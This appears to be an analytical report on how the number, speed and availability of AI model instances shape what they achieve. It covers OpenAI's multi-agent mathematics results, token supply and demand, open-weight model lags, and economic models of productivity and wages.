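If a share s of a job must be done in sequence and the rest can be split evenly among n instances, the time spent on the split part shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the speed-up approaches 1 / s. With s at 10%, a thousand instances make the job 9.9 times faster than one instance would, and no number of instances can make it more than ten times faster.

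The formula assumes that dividing the work takes no time. If a coordinator in the same example needs four seconds to brief each instance and read its report, 90 instances finish the job in 72 minutes. With 1,000 instances, the coordinator needs more than an hour, and the job takes 127 minutes. Beyond some team size, each added instance slows the job. Splitting the coordination among several coordinators would raise that limit, but it would also put more steps between the instances that do the work and the one that assembles it.

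Amdahl's law limits how soon one job can finish, but not how many separate jobs an organisation can do. A hundred instances can do a hundred jobs of ten hours each in ten hours, because none has to wait for another. A company with a large backlog can therefore use many more instances than one with a single urgent project.

### Ten times as many or ten times as fast

Running one instance ten times faster shortens every step of a job, while adding instances shortens only the steps that can be done in parallel. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which one hour is sequential and the other nine can be split evenly. Ten instances at normal speed finish it in 1 hour 54 minutes, and one instance at ten times the speed finishes it in one hour. The fast instance can also do the work of ten slower ones by taking their tasks in turn, and it can learn from its first attempt before it makes the second.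 Ten slow instances can't match its speed when each step depends on the result of the last. For the same total amount of work, one fast instance is therefore at least as useful as several slow ones, but it costs more per token, and hardware limits how fast it can run.

Neither more instances nor faster ones reduce the time spent waiting for something outside the model, such as a chemical reaction or a customer's reply. If three hours of a ten-hour task are waiting, an instance that is ten times as fast needs 3.7 hours, so it finishes the task only 2.7 times as fast. An infinitely fast instance would still need three hours. The next table assumes that the remaining seven hours consist of one hour of sequential thinking and six hours of work that a team can divide.

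| Instances | Time for the job | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| One, at normal speed | 10 hours | 1 |
| 10, at normal speed | 4.6 hours | 2.2 |
| 100, at normal speed | 4.1 hours | 2.5 |
| One, ten times faster | 3.7 hours | 2.7 |
| 100, ten times faster | 3.1 hours | 3.2 |

In the finance study described earlier, agents worked for about seven of the 22 hours it took to produce a typical paper, so making them ten times faster would have sped up production only 1.4 times.

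If the three hours of waiting are for three one-hour experiments that don't depend on one another, a laboratory with enough equipment can run them at the same time and wait only one hour. If each experiment depends on the last, faster thinking alone can't shorten the wait, but a more capable model may do so by choosing better experiments. If it needs one experiment where the old model needed three, and works at ten times normal speed, the job takes 1.7 hours, almost six times faster than at the start.

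### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, described in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), is the best-known case of a large number of agents solving one problem. On 1 September, OpenAI set a model that it had been training for only a few days to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, and on several easier problems. It divided the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

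The agents first succeeded on a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and replaced their model with a further-trained version when one became available. It also used its Codex software to collect and share the groups' most useful ideas. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents proved that the speed of a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can grow without limit in a finite time.

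The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 of them worked for the full 88 hours, each wrote 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second. One instance writing at that speed would have needed a century. Based on the programmer Simon Willison's calculation for the whole effort, the tokens would have cost $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. This fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI's executives cited in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

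This many agents could not have finished so quickly if each step had depended on all the others. They sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. Unless the messages were very long, the agents spent most of their effort working alone. Assigning groups to different versions of the problem and encouraging them to try different approaches made it less likely that they would all fail for the same reason.

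It is harder to tell how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from their ability. OpenAI changed the number of agents, the model and the agents' starting information within the same few days, and it reported no trial with 10,000 copies of an older model or 100 copies of the new one. The Euler result suggests that ability mattered a lot, because a team a hundredth of the size solved a problem that had also resisted mathematicians. Most likely, the new model made success possible and running more agents shortened the search from years to days, though a comparison with the older model could show otherwise.

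Amdahl's law applies even here. After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and have a computer check it. If more agents had cut the search time to zero, the total would have fallen only from 105 hours to 17, a sixfold speedup, unless they could also have shared the work in Lean.

### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

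A month later, OpenAI used an unreleased model in almost the opposite way. It gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers with results on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

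Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, worth $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof used at least 6,500 times as many tokens. The estimate does not fit at least one result, a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in part of the region where they might lie. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues think it took far more computing.

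The model got results on about 9% of the problems. OpenAI counts 63% of those results as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems the model tried. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole project cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. OpenAI got results on several hundred less famous problems for no more than it cost to produce the Navier–Stokes proof.

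Because the problems were separate, 4,000 instances could work on them at once without a coordinator, and doubling the list would have roughly doubled the results if the new problems were no harder. But the number of instances does not explain how a single instance could solve a problem that specialists had left open, so these results are stronger evidence of ability than the Navier–Stokes proof, where thousands of agents shared the work.

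OpenAI had earlier solved ten open problems with an internal version of Astra, weaker than the model that solved Navier–Stokes. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed at roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 a problem, at GPT-5.6 Sol prices.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had not explained its procedure, so outsiders could not tell whether the model produced each proof in one attempt or improved it over many rounds. The model could have made many attempts from a single prompt, but the 20 million tokens estimated by Leech and colleagues leave room for only some retries, not thousands of long ones.

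The results also don't show how many of the remaining 3,600 problems the model would solve with more attempts. If the model had an equal and independent 9% chance on every problem, ten tries would produce results on about 62% of them. If it lacks an idea that the unsolved problems need, ten tries would produce few new results. Iyengar's data on school-level mathematics suggest something in between, but running the model again on the unsolved problems would be a much better test.

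Mathematics suits large numbers of instances unusually well because Lean can check a proof. It rejects any proof with an invalid step, so it comes close to the perfect checker in the table above. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but reading a statement takes much less work than reading a proof. The zeta function paper is 199 pages long, and its formal statement takes nine lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it.

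About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Mathematicians will have to read the roughly 400 other papers without Lean code unless someone translates them into Lean. Running more instances would produce such papers much faster than people could read them.

Marcus also suggested that the system might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data, with no ability outside mathematics. Even if the model is as capable in other fields, running many instances will help less there. Proving a theorem doesn't require laboratory experiments or waiting for customers to reply, and few other fields have a checker as strict as Lean. Forecasts that 10,000 agents will do for biology what they did for fluid equations should allow for the time experiments take and the mistakes their results don't reveal.

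### Which limit binds

The number of instances limits output when there are many separate tasks, the model can do them, and checking the results takes little effort. Examples include translating a large archive and converting thousands of old program functions that already have good tests. More instances can also help when the model usually fails, as in a search for a mathematical counterexample, because one success in 10,000 tries is enough if a computer can detect it.

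Faster instances help more than additional ones when someone is waiting and each step depends on the last. An engineer tracing the cause of a website failure has to see the result of one test before choosing the next, so a hundred agents may help little more than five. In a live conversation with a customer, a second instance cannot answer a question the customer hasn't asked yet.

More instances or faster instances can't shorten a year-long drug trial by much. They can prepare the trial and analyse its data sooner, but it will still take most of a year. A more capable model might choose a better drug to test, which could make a second trial unnecessary.

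Ability also limits what more instances can achieve when they share a misunderstanding or when nobody can easily tell good work from bad. Astra's experiment for Epoch AI is probably an example. Astra set the token budget too low and misread the resulting failures as a finding. A hundred copies might have made the same mistake, and choosing the best of their reports would have required someone who could spot it.

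When people check the output, adding instances increases the amount of acceptable work only until the reviewers are fully occupied. After that, a more capable model can still increase it. Suppose that agents write 1,000 reports a day, half of them acceptable, and that staff can review 200. The company gets 100 acceptable reports a day, and doubling the number of agents would not change that. A model that gets 90% of its reports right would raise the number to 180 with the same reviewers.

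## Who can use a capability, and when

The calculations so far have assumed that anyone who wants to run a model can do so. In practice, the developer must first release the model, the user must qualify to buy access, and the provider must have enough hardware to serve all its customers. If the developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters), anyone with the right hardware can run it without asking permission. A researcher at OpenAI, a bank, a student and someone who wants to run the model at home therefore get the same capability on different dates.

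### Models that stay inside the laboratory

When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its agents were already using a newer, stronger model to work on the Navier–Stokes equations. The 722 mathematics papers of October also came from an unreleased model. Epoch AI says leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. In May 2026, its database listed Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased.

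Companies seldom announce when their staff start using a model, so outsiders know the lag between internal use and release only from scattered cases. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, and according to Epoch, customers could use it from 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. OpenAI's staff must have had it before the announcement, so their head start was longer. The ECI record is rising 14 points a year, or almost five points in four months.

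The head start can also begin before training ends. OpenAI had been training the Navier–Stokes model for only a few days when it began using it. Forecasts about mathematics or AI research should therefore start from the date of internal use, and those about law firms or hospitals from the date of release.

### Who may buy it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, working cyberattacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Anthropic was still reserving its Mythos models for vetted partners.

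OpenAI opened access to Astra much faster. Astra was the company's first model to cross its own "critical" threshold for cyber capability. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that only businesses would get it at first. It reached Microsoft's cloud through a Limited Access Program the same day. A day later it was rolling out to subscribers who pay $100 or $200 a month, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. A staged release can thus delay a user by a day or by many months, though for people who won't pay $100 a month, access depends mainly on price.

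Governments also restrict access by region. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) describes new American rules that stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. People elsewhere can still buy tokens from American data centres, but only while the American government and the provider allow it.

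### Enough hardware to serve everyone

A customer with permission and money may still not get as many tokens as they want. Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded capacity, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, citing the Financial Times). In April 2026 Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering use of its models through OpenClaw, a popular outside agent tool, and subscribers had to pay for that use by the token. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic manager who said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns" of such tools. Anthropic also cut quotas at peak hours.

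Epoch AI investigated whether demand for tokens is outrunning supply. It took Nvidia's latest chips as of the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, and calculated how fast they could serve Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The answer depends on how much text each request contains:

| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second, all chips |
|---|---|
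| 8,000 tokens (ordinary questions) | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens (typical coding agents) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens (agents on long jobs) | 500 million |

Epoch estimated demand by extrapolating from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Most of those were input, so each employee received about a million output tokens a day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software developer who uses AI daily used tokens at either group's rate, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Epoch found that supply grows about 3.4-fold a year, whereas token traffic has grown about tenfold, both at Google and in an estimate for all providers.

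At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year. If demand starts at 4 billion tokens a second and supply at 6 billion, demand overtakes supply in less than five months. If demand starts at 200 million and supply at 20 billion, it takes more than four years. With the longest requests, the high estimate of demand is already eight times the supply. The top of the demand range is probably too high, because it is calculated as if programmers everywhere normally spent up to the limit at one of the world's richest companies. Epoch also warns that token counts mix small models with large ones. Its evidence that demand is growing faster than supply is fairly good, but it isn't enough to predict when the shortage will begin.

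The chip shortage seems to have eased from a peak, but it is too early to call it over. In November 2026 SpaceX, which rents out Nvidia chips, cut its price for small clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, and Parekh reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 older ones. But that month Epoch AI still described demand for chips as exceeding supply, and the market rent for the B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, was 48% higher than in late August.

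### What rationing does to a forecast

When a quota, not the price, limits what customers can buy, lower prices don't lead to more use, though forecasters often assume they do. Suppose a firm has 10,000 tasks a day that an agent could do for $2 each. The firm values 1,000 of them at $30 each, 4,000 at $8 and 5,000 at $3. A forecaster who looked only at the list price would expect the firm to run all 10,000, for a net gain of $57,000 a day.

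Now suppose the provider allows only 3,000 tasks a day. If the firm chooses the most valuable ones, it gains $40,000, which is only 30% less than without the limit, even though it does 70% fewer tasks. If the limit cuts off tasks at random, because it applies whenever the servers are busy, the firm gains about $17,000.

Halving the price to $1 would save the firm $3,000 a day but wouldn't increase the number of tasks it runs. Raising the quota by 1,000 tasks at the old price would be worth $6,000. A forecaster who expects price cuts to increase use will overestimate use while quotas limit it, and will then fail to predict the jump when new hardware arrives and the list price stays the same.

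List prices can fall even as computing becomes scarcer. Between late August and late November 2026, Anthropic's token prices fell by nearly half while chip rents rose. Chip rents, usage limits and peak-hour rules are better signs of scarcity than list prices.

Epoch expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Because small models improve quickly, those users would not necessarily lose capabilities they already use. But they would wait longer for new capabilities, which would go first to programmers and others whose work justifies a high price.

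### Models that anyone can download

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time, and it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success.

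Publishing a model's weights permanently removes the earlier restrictions on access, because the developer can no longer ban a user or withdraw the model. Government review may not apply either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk did not seem to cover open ones.

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. A stricter test, which required the open model's score to be higher, gave a lag of six months.

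Both versions count from the day closed models surpassed a level, not the day they first reached it. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 scored 152 more than eight months later, in April 2026. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken the closed frontier past 152 by November, and counting from then, Kimi K2.6 was only about five months behind. Someone who sees a new ability today and wants to know when it will be free to download needs the longer count, which starts when a closed model first reaches that level.

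Other evidence suggests that four months is too short. The average gap was 8 points, which models take nearly seven months to gain at the usual pace. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train for. About eight months is a safer planning figure for general ability.

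In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks and one almost seven months old on longer simulated attacks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work but found it well behind the strongest closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the narrowing that AISI saw may not have continued.

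| Lag from the closed frontier | Months |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general index, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Open-weight models, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| Open-weight models, cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 |
| Models that fit on one gaming card, August 2025 | 6 to 12 |

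The earlier index figure and the furniture result come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. None of these lags includes the months before a closed model is released, so the lag behind the best model in existence is longer.

A less capable open-weight model can still be the better buy. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If an attempt with Opus costs $1, each success costs about $1.18 with Opus and 15 cents with Ergo. A company with reliable automatic tests could try Ergo first and send the failures to Opus. It would complete at least as many tasks as with Opus alone, at a cost of at most about 53 cents per success. Similarly, AISI found that on tasks both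 models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

### From the data centre to a single graphics card

Few people can run the largest open-weight models themselves. At half a byte each, Kimi K3's parameters alone take up 1,400 gigabytes of memory. That would fill 44 of Nvidia's RTX 5090s, top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most users instead buy tokens from a hosting company, so capacity is again a problem. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI sold to developers daily at the end of March.

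In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, then priced under $2,500, could run small models that matched the best in the world from six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

Agents will probably take longer to reach home computers. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that in about 18 months, one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier on AISI's cyber tasks, so the card would be roughly two years behind. An agent's memory of its own work also has to fit on the card, and a test made up of short questions hardly measures this.

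### What closes the gap

Followers catch up partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers and sometimes its reasoning. This takes far less computing than having the weaker model discover the solutions by trial and error. But an outside developer can only distil a model whose outputs it can obtain. Keeping a model inside the laboratory prevents this, and releasing it only to a few vetted partners makes such copying harder. Parekh counts distillation among the routes that the United States is closing to Chinese companies.

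Followers also benefit from better training methods, which reduce the compute needed to reproduce a given level of ability. Researchers disagree about how fast. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. A later analysis used models from 2023 to 2025 and included all stages of training. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it tracked the smallest amount of training compute used to reach that score over time. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold.

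A critic replied that two models known for wasting compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. He withdrew that objection after removing them lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. His stronger objection was that the rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, which suggests a fragile method. Newer models may also score well because their developers tuned them for the tests, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to inference. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low, and the two sides ended up with similar forecasts. For one level of ability, he predicted a 13-fold fall over the following year, while the analyst expected about 20-fold.

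The rate determines how long a poorer developer must wait. If a follower has 1/R of the leader's compute and the compute required falls F-fold a year, it catches up after

years = ln(R) / ln(F)

A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute needs two and a half years to match the leader's model if the compute required falls threefold a year, one year if it falls 16-fold and eight months if it falls 60-fold. The record of open-weight developers fits the higher rates better. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training compute. At threefold a year, that should have taken more than two years. This one comparison can't establish the rate, because Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative and OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed. But it makes threefold hard to defend for followers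 who can learn from the leader's outputs.

### Having access and using it

Availability sets an upper limit on adoption, meaning how many people use a capability and how much they use it. By mid-2025 practically any programmer could get an AI coding tool, but only about 47% of developers surveyed by the programmers' website Stack Overflow used AI every day. Stewart reported in October 2026 that near-daily AI use had more than doubled.

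Estimates of AI adoption depend on whether they count tokens or revenue. *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026) reports that China was using 140 trillion tokens a day by July 2026, after a thousandfold rise. Google was processing about 100 trillion a day worldwide in the spring. But China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese users may be paying much less per token, using more free services, or both.

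Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use AI. Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or more than 23 million per employee per day, of which the models generated only about a million. The rest was input, much of it probably processed more than once. If Meta's agents began reading twice as many files for the same results, its token use would nearly double with no new users.

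### A hundred firms or a billion people

Forecasts based on the same capability and cost can still differ greatly if they are based on different numbers of users. Suppose a model can review a contract as well as a lawyer who charges $100, and does it for $10, including the cost of checking its work. If only 100 law firms have the model and each reviews 10,000 contracts a year, together they save $90 million a year. They can keep most of that because their competitors still have to charge about $100. If everyone has the model, competition pushes the price towards $10 and clients keep the savings. Many people who would never have paid $100 will also have their contracts reviewed. If a billion users each have one contract reviewed a year, that is a thousand times as many reviews as the 100 firms do.

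Some uses lose value as more people adopt them. If 100 investment firms have a model that predicts company profits slightly better than the market does, they can make money from it. Once every investor has the model, share prices already reflect its predictions. A translation, by contrast, is just as useful to a reader when everyone else can get one too.

Concentrated access can also achieve things that wide access cannot. The tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem would come to about 130 each, or roughly one paragraph, if divided among a billion people. A laboratory that keeps a scarce model to itself may get a famous proof from the same hardware that would give each member of the public only brief help.

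Wide access works better than narrow access when the best use of a model is one that hardly anyone would think of. If one user in a million would think of it, there is about a 0.01% chance that any of 100 firms will, while about 1,000 people in a billion will. The same arithmetic applies to rare harmful uses, which is why Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview.

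## How each dimension affects output, wages and jobs

Economists who study automation divide work into tasks, such as threshing grain or drafting a contract, and ask whether a person or a machine will do each one. Capability determines which tasks AI could do, and cost determines which of those tasks employers use it for. The number of instances determines how much of the work AI does, and availability determines who gains and when.

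Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, combines the first three in one equation:

work done on a task = human labour + compute / α

Here α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work. It is infinite for a task that AI cannot do at all. A gain in capability makes α finite, and later gains in efficiency lower it further. New chips increase the total compute the economy can divide among its tasks.

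Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, also count the time people spend reviewing and correcting the result. If each hour of work that AI takes over still requires v hours of review, an employer saves money when

α × price of compute < (1 − v) × wage

For a task that would take a worker an hour at a wage of $40 an hour, AI is worth using if its output takes 15 minutes to review and the compute costs less than $30. If the review takes 54 minutes, the compute must cost less than $4.

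A smaller model can add more to output than a more capable one when electricity is scarce. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models on 220 professional tasks and valued each acceptable result at what an expert would have earned for the same work. After running costs, GLM 5.2 produced about $72 of value per task. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, produced about $40 but used less than a quarter of the energy. A company with enough electricity for all its tasks would get more value from GLM 5.2. If electricity limited how many tasks it could complete with either model, it would get about two and a half times as much value from Gemma, because it could complete over four times as many tasks. These values are approximate because an AI judge graded the work, and it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

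### A rule for small changes

If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with fewer resources. For small changes, economists use a simple approximation:

productivity gain = affected share of the economy × average cost saving

If AI affects 5% of the economy and cuts costs there by 30%, productivity rises by 1.5%. This calculation, a version of Hulten's theorem, multiplies the affected share of the economy by the cost saving. The share depends on AI's capability and cost, while the saving depends only on its cost.

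In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) applied the rule to existing estimates of which tasks AI affects and how much it saves on them. He found that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade, or under 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated 0.7 points a year, or about 7% over the decade. A sevenfold disagreement can come entirely from different estimates of how much of the economy AI affects. If the average saving were 30%, a total gain of 1% would mean AI affects about 3% of the economy, and a gain of 7% would mean about 23%.

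The saving also depends on what AI replaces. Zeinali and colleagues found that GLM 5.2's net value per unit of energy fell by 70% when they compared it with experts who were already using AI, because those experts worked faster and produced better results. A forecaster who adds the full savings from AI assistants to the full savings from automation will therefore count some savings twice.

The rule does not work for tasks that nobody did before, because their share of today's economy is zero. It assigns no value to a proof that no mathematician could find, or to contract reviews that clients would not have bought at the old price. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important channels, including research, where wider use of deep learning could double productivity growth. That is a good reason not to read his estimate as a forecast of AI's total effect, but it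 doesn't show that productivity growth will double.

The rule is also less reliable for very large changes, because it uses each task's current share of spending, and that share changes as the task gets cheaper. Whether the share grows or shrinks depends on how easily the cheap task can replace others.

### Tasks that need each other

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily producers switch between tasks. If one task's price falls by 1% relative to another's, its relative use rises by about σ%. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements. Use of the cheaper task then rises by less than its price falls, so its share of spending shrinks.

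Take a firm of building surveyors that needs two equally important tasks, writing reports (A) and inspecting buildings (B). If A and B are measured relative to today's amounts,

output = (½ × A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows what happens to output if AI increases the supply of reports while the number of inspections stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times as many reports | Unlimited reports |
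|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 times today's output | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.82 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.16 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.33 times | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.3, the firm gets almost all the benefit by the time it has ten times as many reports. After that, cheaper tokens and more instances add almost nothing, and the firm needs more inspectors or a machine that can inspect buildings to gain much more.

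Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3 as their main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between tasks for the whole economy. The studies they cite put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, which they treat as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks because it also reflects machines taking over tasks from people. They also cite spending on computers as evidence that the elasticity is low. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

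The computer data fit an elasticity below 1, but they don't show that AI's share will also fall. A machine's share shrinks when it gets cheaper at the tasks it already does, and grows when it takes over new ones. AI may take over new tasks faster than earlier computers did.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the essential tasks that limit total output weak links. If machines improve only at the tasks they already do, the tasks that people still do soon limit output. From 1950 to 2023, total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of capital and labour, grew 1.2% a year in American private business. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of this growth would have disappeared if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no more tasks after 1950.

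The estimate depends on how many tasks machines took over each year, which official statistics don't track. Jones and Tonetti got these numbers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and call this a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, and the historical evidence becomes much weaker.

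They then ask what would happen if AI did some share s of the economy's work for free and in unlimited amounts. If nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With an elasticity of 0.3, automating all the work of the software industry, about 2% of the economy, would raise output by less than 1%. If cognitive work is a third of the economy, automating all of it would raise output by just under 20%.

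These gains are small partly because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks constant, so the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were worth as much per hour there, those tasks would produce half as much again. The total gain from automating cognitive work would then be much larger:

| Elasticity of substitution | Displaced workers produce nothing | Displaced workers move to other tasks |
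|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The simple rule gives 33% in every case. Accountants cannot quickly become electricians, so the first column is closer to the short run and the second to the long run. A forecast of output therefore also needs an estimate of how fast people can change jobs.

Jones and Tonetti's growth simulations let workers move between tasks and machines take over research. If machines everywhere keep improving at the historical pace of private business, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is nearly 10% by 2040. Income in this version of the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

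The argument depends mainly on capability, especially on whether AI can do the last few essential tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of the weak links, the essential tasks that limit output.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to the weight economists give these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, finds much of Jones's view sensible but expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The critics have a good case on timing, because Jones and Tonetti base their dates on the record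 of earlier machines, which may be a poor guide to systems that can attempt almost any cognitive task. But for automation to come earlier, AI would still have to do the remaining tasks, and nobody has measured how hard most of them are for AI.

### Wages and the price of compute

Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work if given enough compute. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. As compute grows, AI comes to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. Output then grows in line with compute.

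Once AI can do everything a worker can do, an employer will not pay the worker more than the equivalent compute would cost:

highest wage = compute needed to match the worker × rental price of compute

If matching an hour of an engineer's work takes three hours on a chip that rents for $12 an hour, the engineer can earn at most $36 an hour. Better algorithms that cut the time to one hour would lower the limit to $12, as would a new supply of chips that cut the rent to $4. A chip shortage would protect wages in this scenario by raising the limit.

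This limit does not yet apply to most workers. On METR's software tasks, an agent's successful attempts typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge, but engineers' pay has not fallen to that level because employers still have to pay them for work that agents fail at. For now, the gaps in AI's capability support their wages more than the price of compute does.

Restrepo shows that total wages would still be at least as high as before AI. Any group of workers could ignore AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay workers as a whole at least that much. Some people could still end up much worse off. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If AI companies bid up the price of land or energy, workers could not simply go back to producing as they did before.

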